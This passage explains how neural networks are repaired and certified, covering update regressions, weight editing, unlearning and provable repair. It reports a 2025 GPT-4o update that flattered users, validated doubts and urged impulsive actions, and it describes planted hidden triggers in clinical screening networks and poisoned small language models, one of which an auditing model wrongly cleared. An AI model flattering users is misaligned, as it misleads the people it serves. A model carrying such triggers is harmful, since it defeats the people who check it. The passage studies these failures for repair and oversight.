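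Giving more weight to the examples that the old model had got right was much less effective, reducing the regression rate only to 5.72%. On a second set of pictures, showing plants and animals, it raised the rate from 7.77% to 11.07%. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained networks did best, at 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many parameters. Even that method left some regressions, and the measured reduction applies to pictures like those in the test set.

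An update can also make a model easier to attack without raising the negative flip rate. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that the old and new models both get right, but that an attacker can alter to cause errors only in the new one.

Updates to language models also fix some errors while introducing others on inputs the old model handled correctly. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates of these "negative flips" above 60% for some updates and tasks, with more flips when the update brought a smaller improvement. Adding a small component trained to stay compatible with the old model reduced the flips while mostly keeping the gains.

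In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the model. Replacing Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 with version 3.5 raised the share of grades that matched the human grade from 46.8% to 54.1% on one set of queries and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another. But version 3.5 misjudged 5.7% of the passages that version 3.1 had judged correctly.

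The effect of the update also depended on the instructions. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, agreement with the human grades on the first set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. A company that had tested the update only with the second set of instructions could have adopted it without noticing the large drop under the first.

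Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which answers an update would break. They compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a standard set of programming problems, each old version had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those, so the regression rate was at least 8% and could have been as high as 40%. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of previously correct cases, whereas Yan and colleagues divide by all cases. By Sheng and Lu's measure, Yan's 5.2% would be about 6.6%.

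One of the broken answers concerned a teacher with 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, running without its reasoning mode, answered $2,925, the total from counting only 5 weekday classes in the whole week instead of 25. This is an ordinary problem well within the older model's ability, and Sheng and Lu found that the older model's difficulty with a question does not fully explain which answers flip.

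Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs computable for each question. The new model's confidence was the most useful for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same answer helped more often. No sign worked best across all tasks and updates. They suggest sending the riskiest questions back to the old model, which could reduce regressions but requires running both models and learning which sign to trust for each update.

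### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Counting negative flips requires a right answer for each case. *FlipGuard* (2024) notes that this is difficult when developers train a chatbot to suit people's preferences, because the quality of a reply is hard to judge. A model can therefore get worse without the decline appearing in any score.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged flattery.

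OpenAI had further trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

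Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give them 4 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6. The change in weighting reverses which kind of reply training favours, even though neither signal is obviously faulty.

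The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, without identifying flattery as the problem, and OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. Their approval was poor evidence that the model was not flattering them, since people who enjoy flattery tend to approve of a model that flatters them.

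OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. The change reduced the harm quickly but left the new weights in place. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring the old version was more reliable than retraining would have been. Retraining against flattery would have produced a third model, which might have stopped flattering only on the training examples, or acquired some other fault. OpenAI would have had to judge it with largely the same checks that the bad update had just passed. The old weights had already been in public use, and restoring them brought back the same behaviour, including on inputs that nobody had thought to test.

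A rollback also discards the update's improvements and restores the old version's faults. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the previous version may also have been prone to it. A rollback helps only when the update introduced the fault. KataGo's developers had no earlier version that could handle rings.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, could now block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let some users try certain updates early and comment on them, and announce even small updates. The new tests should catch flattery if it returns. The testers' impressions may be more useful for finding a new kind of fault, because a person can notice that a model feels wrong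 before anyone has named the problem.

### Repairs that survived new attacks

Retraining has a better record when people can state exactly which changes to an input the model should resist and can search those changes cheaply. The main example is the image classifier that Aleksander Madry and colleagues described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). An attacker can make an ordinary classifier fail on almost any picture by altering the pixels slightly. Madry's team trained theirs to minimise the worst loss that such an alteration could cause:

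minimise the average of max L(x + d, y), with every |dᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, y is its label, d is the alteration to the picture, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. At each training step, the procedure searched for an alteration that would worsen the current network's performance, then trained the network on the altered picture. Training therefore used new attacks aimed at the network's latest weaknesses, rather than a fixed set.

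Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested this defence and eight others in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), using new attacks they had designed. They defeated six of the nine completely and one partly. The two that held up both trained the network on attacked pictures. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, Madry's network still classified about 47% correctly when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. An ordinary network scores close to zero under such attacks. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein applied a stronger combination of attacks to Madry's network, which lowered its score only to about 44%.

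This is good evidence that the training removed many failures instead of hiding them from one attack. Formal proofs about networks trained for robustness also support this conclusion. But the repair is partial. Madry's network still failed on more than half of the attacked pictures, and both the training and the proofs cover only changes within the limit.

Finding an attack on an image classifier takes a few steps of calculation, so each round of training can include a new one. Finding an attack on a Go program takes a long series of games. In a nine-round arms race run by Tseng and colleagues, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if researchers found a way to produce a wide variety of attacks with less computing, partly because defending against any one fixed attack was easy.

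One new attacker trained against the final defender of the arms race from an early starting point, without using any of the attackers from the nine rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, compared with 97% for the original attack at 4,096. At that setting, the new attacker stopped improving after about 1,400 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Its failure there is better evidence of a repair than the defender's wins against old attackers, because the new attacker trained against the repaired program. But the attacker from the ninth round, which had built on all the earlier ones, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

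## Repair by changing selected weights

Fine-tuning adjusts nearly every weight in a network. The alternative is to find the few weights behind a fault and change only those. This is easy in the original two-sensor alarm, because changing the −1 to −2 raises the threshold from 1 degree to 2 and has no other effect.

Even there, editing other weights instead of the −1 can have the same effect. Halving all the first-layer weights gives h1 = ReLU(0.5x − 0.5y) and h2 = ReLU(0.5y − 0.5x). This halves h1 + h2, so the alarm again sounds only for gaps above 2 degrees. The two edited networks behave identically on every input, although they have no changed weight in common. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the edited weights stored the rule. When nobody knows what the weights do, an editor first has to work out which ones to change and what else depends on them.

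### An audit of networks that screen radiotherapy requests

Since late 2026, researchers have been giving this job to large language models. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested it on small networks in which they had planted faults. Each network screens requests for radiotherapy plans for head and neck cancer. A request sets a dose for the tumour and limits for nearby organs, and some requests are impossible to meet. The network reads eight numbers from the request and either sends it to automated planning or escalates it to a physicist.

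A written protocol requires escalation if the dose wanted across the target exceeds the cap on the target's hottest point, or if too much of the jawbone lies inside the target for the bone to stay under its limit. It also requires escalation if the limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows, or if the request names a structure that is missing from the patient's data.

The main networks had two layers of 16 ReLU neurons and 433 parameters. To hide a rule from a network, the researchers arranged the training data so that the rule applied only when another rule also applied. If every request with an impossible cord limit also names a missing structure, a network can get every training case right without using the cord limit. This is the same kind of shortcut as steering by the grass. In other networks, they shifted the threshold of the cord rule by 3 gray (Gy, the unit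 of radiation dose), or planted a hidden trigger that sent requests with missing structures to automated planning if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights as text. It had no data and could not run the network or execute code. It had to decide whether the network followed the protocol, describe any requests on which the network didn't, and return the smallest set of weight changes that would correct the network.

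For the shifted threshold, the reasoning can be followed by hand. Some neurons in the first layer compare the cord floor, which is the lowest dose the anatomy allows, with the cord limit in the request. Such a neuron has a weight w on the floor, about −w on the limit, and a bias b. Since the inputs are doses divided by 10 after subtracting a constant, the neuron switches on when

w × (floor − limit)/10 + b > 0

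or, for positive w, when the floor exceeds the limit by more than −10b/w. With invented values of w = 2 and b = −0.54, that is 2.7 Gy. The protocol requires escalation as soon as the floor exceeds the limit, so this neuron responds too late, and changing b to 0 corrects it. The real repairs of this fault changed only the biases of one to three neurons, which is much the same operation as changing the alarm's −1 to −2.

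Nusrat and Nusrat checked each claim and repair on about 420,000 requests. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, and its edits repaired all 16.

| Planted fault | Named by Claude from the weights | Found by a simple weight statistic | Found by Claude from up to 150 test requests | Parameters changed in successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose cap ignored | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3, 3, 39 |
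| Jawbone ignored | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 21, 24, 53 |
| Cord limit ignored | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Missing structure ignored | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Cord threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 |

The median repair changed 3 of the 433 parameters. Fourteen of the 16 repairs broke no correct decision in the test set. The other two, both for the shifted threshold, broke 2 and 18, and in each of these decisions the network escalated a request it could have let through. Where the network had no working detector for a rule, Claude usually built one from neurons that were almost never active, so the edit had little existing behaviour to disturb.

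However, even a small edit can be unsafe. For one of the trigger networks, Claude wrongly reported a fault in the jawbone rule. Its edit changed only one parameter, but it left the trigger in place and turned 1,181 correct decisions into missed escalations.

### Simpler ways to find and repair the same faults

The simple statistics in the table use no language model. A network that ignores a rule tends to have small first-layer weights on the inputs for that rule, so one statistic identifies the rule with the smallest weights. The other calculates where the cord neurons switch on. Together they found every fault except the triggers. But the researchers chose these statistics knowing what kinds of fault to look for, while Claude had to decide for itself what to check.

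Direct testing was even better at finding faults. Because the protocol is simple enough to write as code, the researchers could compare each network's decisions with the correct ones on 399,528 requests. The flawed networks made between 354 and 76,876 errors, and the healthy ones made at most 3. Testing all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds, while reading the weights of one usually took minutes or tens of minutes. Even the trigger networks could be told apart from the healthy ones, although these requests excluded the range of volumes that set off the trigger.

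Fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labelled requests, with the networks' original training settings, repaired all 18 flawed networks in about 3 seconds each. It changed 432 or 433 of each network's parameters and broke between 0 and 114 correct decisions, with a median of 3. Claude's repairs have the advantage that a physicist can read them. If one bias has moved from −0.54 to 0, the physicist can work out which neuron will respond earlier and by how much, but nobody can review 433 small adjustments that way. Fine-tuning also had the labels for exactly the requests that each network got wrong, and a hospital wouldn't have those labels if it couldn't write down the right answers.

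A script whose input identified the broken rule also repaired all 18 networks, by writing a detector for that rule into rarely used neurons. But it broke correct decisions in 6 of them, as many as 5,074 in one network. Avoiding side effects therefore takes some care even when the fault is known.

### Repairs that failed in 16-bit arithmetic

Some of Claude's repairs worked in the tests but failed when the researchers ran the same networks in 16-bit floating point, a format that often makes networks faster. Claude had sometimes given a neuron weights as large as 20 million to make it act like a sharp switch, and the largest number this format can hold is 65,504.

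A weight of 100,000 becomes infinity in 16-bit arithmetic. When the network multiplies infinity by zero, or subtracts one infinity from another, it gets the special value "not a number". The network escalates a request if its score is above 0, and this test is always false for "not a number". Every request therefore went to automated planning, including those that should have gone to a physicist. Accuracy fell to 24.8%, the share of requests that needed no escalation.

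Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed in this format, including two of the three repairs of the jawbone rule in the main set of networks. One repair of the dose cap had weights of about 50,000, which fit the format, but the network's accuracy still fell to 78.5%, probably because some of the sums overflowed. A hospital that checked these repairs in the usual 32-bit format and then ran them in the faster one would have installed a network far more dangerous than the faulty original.

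### Why it matters more to clear a healthy network

Claude did much worse with the five networks that had nothing wrong with them, each of which made at most 7 errors on the test requests. It cleared two of them without being forced to answer. It cleared a third only after the researchers told it that its time was up, and described that answer as tentative. When forced to answer on the fourth, it reported a fault that didn't exist, and the two-parameter "repair" broke 2,018 correct decisions. It never reached a verdict on the fifth.

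This result matters more for certification than the 16 faults do. A reported fault can be checked directly. If Claude reports that a network ignores the cord limit, a physicist can test this by running a few hundred requests with impossible cord limits. After a report that nothing is wrong, the physicist has no particular requests to run. A hospital could rely on such a report only if the auditor rarely missed a fault, and Claude also cleared one of the networks with a hidden trigger.

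Claude also missed a fault that the researchers had not planted. In a pilot study, four networks had been trained to ignore the jawbone rule, and Claude found and repaired this fault in all four. But the same networks also sent to automated planning about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure, and Claude did not report this in any of them.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to Claude, because an automatic safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks but only one of the 23 audits of the ordinary faults. Claude took 38 minutes and about 275,000 tokens to clear one of the two networks it cleared, and more time might well have helped. Nusrat and Nusrat think formal verification would probably do better on networks of this size.

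### Weight-space programming

The method comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026). In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads and writes another network's weights directly, without gradient descent. The researchers had GPT-6 Astra identify what small networks had been trained to do, write game-playing networks from scratch and repair networks that failed.

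The best-known repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. It solved only 7.9% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports that 93% of its answers looped through the same reasoning until they reached the length limit. Astra could run the model up to 50 times on practice problems. Astra traced the loops to a pattern of activity that two of the layers produced, and subtracted that pattern from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score rose to 48.1%.

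Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming*, and Takehi and colleagues acknowledge, that the edit removed an obstacle but added no mathematical ability. Astra raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The repair also depended partly on luck. Given 25 runs of the Qwen model instead of 50, Astra reached only 14.1%.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the Qwen model's score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Claude made a quite different edit, changing the output stage and leaving the looping pattern in place. The edit made the model's choice of words more random and adjusted how readily it wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. The added randomness alone raised the score to about 21%. Two edits in different parts of the model had nearly the same effect on the score,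 just as there were two ways to raise the alarm's threshold. Neither result establishes that the editor found the one cause of the loops. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that an editor may have found a successful edit by trial and error rather than by understanding the weights.

*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how a model's behaviour can recover although its weights do not. Suppose a fault adds (3, 0) to the weights (1, 2), making them (4, 2). An editor who finds the first weight suspicious and sets it to zero gets (0, 2). The model may work again, but the edit has removed the original 1 along with the fault. Whatever depended on that 1 is now slightly wrong, perhaps only on untested inputs. In the paper's experiments on damaged language models, a fixed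 rule for removing suspicious patterns often did as well as a language model that chose its edits. On one damaged model, the rule restored accuracy to 66.15% and the language model restored it to 65.62%.

At the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that Astra can write working networks, and found that these networks are unusually easy to read. Astra's network for the game Breakout had only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486, and two language models translated it back into ordinary code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Trained networks are harder to read. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to find small language models that had been poisoned with a hidden trigger, it picked out the poisoned model in all 10 runs in the easiest setting, but it never found the trigger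 itself.

### What happens in larger networks

The clinical networks have at most 4,801 parameters. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) damaged 42 networks with between 1 million and 230 million parameters. Each received two or three faults, such as neurons connected in the wrong order. The language models could run code and run the damaged network 50 times, but had only 25 minutes. Claude Opus 5.5, which had repaired nearly all the clinical networks, solved 2 of the 42 problems. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 30 or 31.

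The models usually found the damaged weights. Their most common mistake was to undo a correct edit because the network's score had not improved. When a network has two faults, correcting only one may barely change the score. More time helped a great deal. On nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% of the lost performance in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours. Models have also improved quickly, since no model released before September 2026 solved more than one problem.

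Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, got better results from Claude Opus 5.5 on image models with the kinds of faults that occur when engineers move a model to a new system, such as a table of weights stored in the wrong order. Claude repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and did not edit any of 21 healthy ones. This doesn't establish that it can reliably recognize a healthy network, an ability missing in the clinical study, because it also judged some faulty models healthy. Claude compared the activity in each layer with averages that many networks store from their training. One of the models, a vision transformer, stores no such averages, and Claude missed faults in it that lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points. When the researchers supplied the averages, Claude stopped missing these faults.

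Li and colleagues also compared Claude with a script they wrote after seeing Claude's solutions. The script repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, and Claude repaired 33. On five kinds of fault that the script did not cover, Claude repaired 15 of 15 and the script repaired 4. A language model is therefore most useful when nobody knows what kind of fault to expect, which agrees with the clinical study.

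Results on language models are less consistent. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra try to improve the small Qwen model and a 9-billion-parameter version on seven sets of questions. Three attempts to improve the small model's mathematics raised its score by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. The best of the three changed 1,023 numbers and the worst changed about a million. Gains on the larger model were at most about 3 points. It's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to size, because the larger model already solved 97.7% of the mathematics problems and had little room to improve. In 6 of the 16 attempts, Astra judged no edit reliable enough and kept the original weights.

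In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) asked language models to tell impossible edits from difficult ones. An edit was impossible if the network had never learned the necessary knowledge. The three Claude models they tested did about as well as guessing. An editor that can't tell when an edit is impossible may keep changing a network that it can't improve. Another benchmark, *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), covers language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and does not establish how its results would change with model size.

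Size is not the only obstacle, though. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems on networks small enough that size could not explain a failure. It solved all 448 problems where the weights alone determined the right answer, but 69% of those where the answer depended on how a trained network would behave on real data that Astra could not see.

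In one of the failures, Astra had to merge pairs of similar dog breeds into single classes, and did so by averaging their weights. A network scores a photograph for each breed by multiplying the photograph's features by that breed's weights and adding up the results. In an invented example, one breed has weights (4, 0) and the other (0, 4). A photograph of the first breed with features (1, 0) scores 4 for that breed. The averaged weights, (2, 2), give it only 2, so an unrelated class that scores 3 wins. Taking the larger weight in each position gives (4, 4) and keeps the score at 4. Astra used averages or something close to them on all ten networks without testing the result, and all ten failed. Taking the maximum would have worked on eight.

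It was also poor at judging repairs. In one task it had to decide which of ten proposed repairs would restore a damaged classifier's accuracy. On the hardest versions, where some proposals only just passed or failed, it solved 2 of 27. This limit may not last, because GPT-6.2 Astra solved 29 of 30 problems chosen from those that had given its predecessor the most trouble, while the predecessor solved 13. Both models could inspect every weight in these networks, but the older one had no reliable way to tell how the weights would behave on photographs, which somebody certifying a repair also needs to know.

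### Editing a single fact

Researchers were changing selected weights in language models well before 2026, mostly to correct facts. For example, if a model was trained before an election, its owner may want to update the president's name without retraining the model. Kevin Meng and colleagues popularized this approach with ROME, a method they described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

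Meng's team first looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave it a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the model's internal representation of "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original activity at one point at a time and measured how much more likely the right answer became. Restoring certain middle layers at the last word of the subject's name had a large effect. They concluded that those layers look up facts about the subject, and edited the weights there.

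The edit treats a layer as a table that turns a key, which represents the subject, into a value, which represents what the model knows about it. If W is the table of weights, k the key for the Eiffel Tower and v the value that would make the model answer "Rome", a simplified version of the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new table gives exactly v for the key k, but it also changes the value for every key that overlaps with k. Suppose the Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0) and the Louvre has the key (0.8, 0.6). Their overlap is 0.8, so the Louvre's value shifts 80% as much as the tower's, and the model may start to place the Louvre in Rome too. ROME reduces these side effects by adjusting the edit to change the values for common keys as little as possible. It can't eliminate them, because a model stores facts about far more subjects than a layer has independent directions.

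In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether the search for the right layer was necessary. They edited the same facts in many different layers and found that the tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed. Edits often worked well in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. This is possible because a layer after the ones that store the fact can override what they look up, and a layer before them can change what they receive, just as halving the alarm's first-layer weights changes the effect of a threshold in the last layer. Tracing may still correctly describe how the model recalls a fact, even though it doesn't show which weights to edit.

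Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. If a model learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, it should be able to work out that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues built a test of 5,000 edits with such consequences. The editing methods of the time changed the model's answer about the edited fact but mostly failed to make the related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better than any of them.

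Until recently, published success rates for single edits were close to 100%. Wanli Yang, Fei Sun and colleagues showed in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) that much of this came from how researchers had measured success. In most tests, the model received the correct answer up to each word and had to predict only the next one. Suppose the right answer is "New York City" and the edited model would actually answer "Los Angeles". It gets the first word wrong, but the test then supplies "New", which makes "York" easy to guess, and then "New York", which makes "City" easy to guess. The model scores two out of three, even though its own answer would have been wrong. When Yang's team let models write their own answers to ordinary questions, average success fell from the reported 96.8% to 38.5%. After 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, the editing methods failed almost completely.

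Storing new facts outside the network avoids this accumulation of damage. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* describes a small language model with a separate layer for edited facts, which needs no training. After 10,000 edits, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of reworded ones correctly, and 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions were unchanged. When fine-tuned on the same facts instead, the model recalled at most 36.3% of them and became much worse at predicting ordinary text. A separate layer is also easier to inspect, since each entry is there for a known reason. However, the old facts presumably remain in the underlying network.

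### Whether removed knowledge is gone

Some edits are meant to remove information from a model, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. Researchers call this unlearning, and they usually test it by asking the model questions about the removed material. But a model can stop answering those questions while its weights still contain the information.

The tank alarm shows the difference. Suppose someone wants the alarm to stop responding when the second sensor reads too high, and sets the output weight on h2 to zero. The neuron h2 still calculates how far y exceeds x, but the result no longer affects the score, which is now −1 for readings of 20 and 23. Training that weight on this one example, with a target score of 1, gives a slope of 2 × (−1 − 1) × 3 = −12, and one step with a multiple of 0.1 moves the weight from 0 to 1.2. The alarm then responds again whenever the second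 sensor reads too high, although the training included only one pair of readings. If the weights *into* h2 had also been zero, h2 would always have been 0 and so would the slope, so the same training would not have restored the response.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used unlearning methods to try to remove a set of facts from language models, retrained the models on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The facts were independent, so the models could not have worked out the second group from the first. Retraining nevertheless recovered 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy on the second group, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

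Supposedly forgotten knowledge can also come back by accident, when a company compresses the model by rounding its weights. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that models showed 21% of this knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding can cancel such small changes. If an edit moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the compressed model stores only one decimal place, both become 0.5. The clinical repairs had the opposite problem in 16-bit arithmetic, where they failed because some of their changes were too large for the format.

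More recent methods do better by not relying on an edit to the original weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a model to behave exactly like one that had never seen the unwanted material, but a little further training brought the hidden ability back. They then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new network learned the behaviour but mostly not the hidden ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the data before training. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on such text, far more than earlier methods had, but could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt.

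Both methods take much more computation than an edit because they require training a network from scratch. They also make a more convincing case that the knowledge is absent, since a network can hardly contain something it could not have learned. After an edit, the evidence of removal is that particular attempts to recover the knowledge have failed, and a stronger attempt may succeed.

### Repairs with a proof

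An edit can come with a mathematical guarantee if its goal is precise enough. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur take a list of inputs and a requirement for the output on each, then calculate the smallest change to one layer's weights that meets every requirement.

The alarm with the flipped sign can again serve as an example. Its score is a × h1 + c × h2 + b, with a = 1, c = −1 and b = −1. Suppose an engineer requires a score of at least 1 for readings of 20 and 23, and a score of at most 0 for readings of 20.7 and 20 and for two readings of 20. These requirements are

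3c + b ≥ 1

0.7a + b ≤ 0

b ≤ 0

Finding the smallest total change to a, c and b that satisfies such inequalities is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently even with many variables. Here the smallest change raises c to 2/3 and leaves a and b as they are. This repair is better than both repairs that gradient descent produced from a single example, because it adds no false alarms on the listed readings and is certain to work on all three.

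With c at 2/3, the alarm is still wrong for some other readings. It sounds only when the second sensor reads more than 1.5 degrees too high, so it misses a gap of 1.2 degrees. The calculation finds the smallest change that meets the listed requirements, and none of those requirements covered gaps between 1 and 1.5 degrees.

In a deep network the requirements are not normally linear, because changing a weight in an early layer can switch later neurons on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. The unedited copy determines which neurons are on, and the edited copy calculates the values. For any input, the output then depends linearly on the edited layer's weights. If the calculation finds no solution, no change to this layer of the two-copy network can meet the requirements.

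The method can also cover a continuous range of inputs. Suppose the engineer requires a score of at least 0.25 whenever x is 20 and y is anywhere from 21.25 to 25. The score changes linearly over that range, so meeting the requirement at both end points proves that it holds for the infinitely many readings between them. The smallest change is now to raise c to 1, which happens to give the correct rule. For a larger network, the method first divides the range into pieces on which the network is linear and then checks the corners of each piece.

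The number of corners limits what such a proof can cover. A box in eight dimensions, like a range of radiotherapy requests, has 256 corners. A box around a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴, more than any computer could list. The method in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhe Tao and colleagues, 2023) doesn't need two copies of the network, can change several layers, and handles larger problems, but it also describes each range by its corners. Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), write that repair methods that give proofs often have difficulty with larger networks. Their method locates suspicious neurons and searches for better weights. It works on more kinds of network and typically lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but it offers no proof that the fault is gone.

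These guarantees cover only the listed points and ranges. The one-parameter edit that broke 1,181 clinical decisions shows that the smallest change to the weights may not be the smallest change to the network's behaviour. Researchers therefore still run ordinary regression tests on provably repaired networks.

Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li also found a way to limit the side effects, in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2022). They add a small network that is active only in and just around the region where the fault occurred, and leave the existing weights unchanged. They can prove that the faulty input now gets the right output and that inputs away from the region get exactly the same output as before. The repair therefore doesn't fix the same fault if it occurs anywhere else.

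## How regulators and evaluators judge a model they cannot read

Officials have to decide whether a neural network may help fly an aircraft, or whether a recalled car is safe again, before anyone can read the network or prove much about it. They mostly judge how the developer built the model and how it performs in tests and in use. When that evidence is weak, they can restrict the model to tasks where a failure would do little harm.

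### What aviation authorities require of ordinary software

Aviation authorities in Europe and North America judge the software on board aircraft by a standard called DO-178C. The software gets a level from A, where a failure could prevent a safe landing, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Developers must supply more evidence for software whose failure could do more harm.

Much of this evidence consists of tracing. Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools for aircraft software, explains that developers must trace each system requirement to more detailed software requirements and then to source code. They must also trace every piece of code back to a requirement. According to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*, levels A, B and C require tracing to the code, while level D requires it only for the high-level requirements.

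The developers write tests from the requirements, then check how much of the code the tests ran. Suppose an engineer writes a tank alarm by hand with three yes-or-no conditions: the sensors disagree, a temperature reading is too high, and the maintenance switch is on.

alarm if (disagree or hot) and not maintenance

At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here.

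| Test | Disagree? | Hot? | Maintenance? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the sensors disagree, and the outcome changes. Tests 2 and 3 isolate heat in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate the maintenance switch. A decision with ten conditions usually needs about 11 such tests, although its conditions can combine in 1,024 ways.

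These checks would probably expose a hidden trigger in hand-written code. If no requirement mentions the maintenance switch, reviewers who trace the code back to the requirements will find a condition that nobody asked for. Tests written from the requirements will also leave the switch off, so the coverage check will show that one condition never changed the outcome. The developers then have to remove the condition or justify it.

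Levy and Perl write that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed under this standard. But tracing cannot show that a requirement is unsafe. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor. The code did roughly what its designers intended, and the fault was mainly in the design.

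### What a trained network cannot supply

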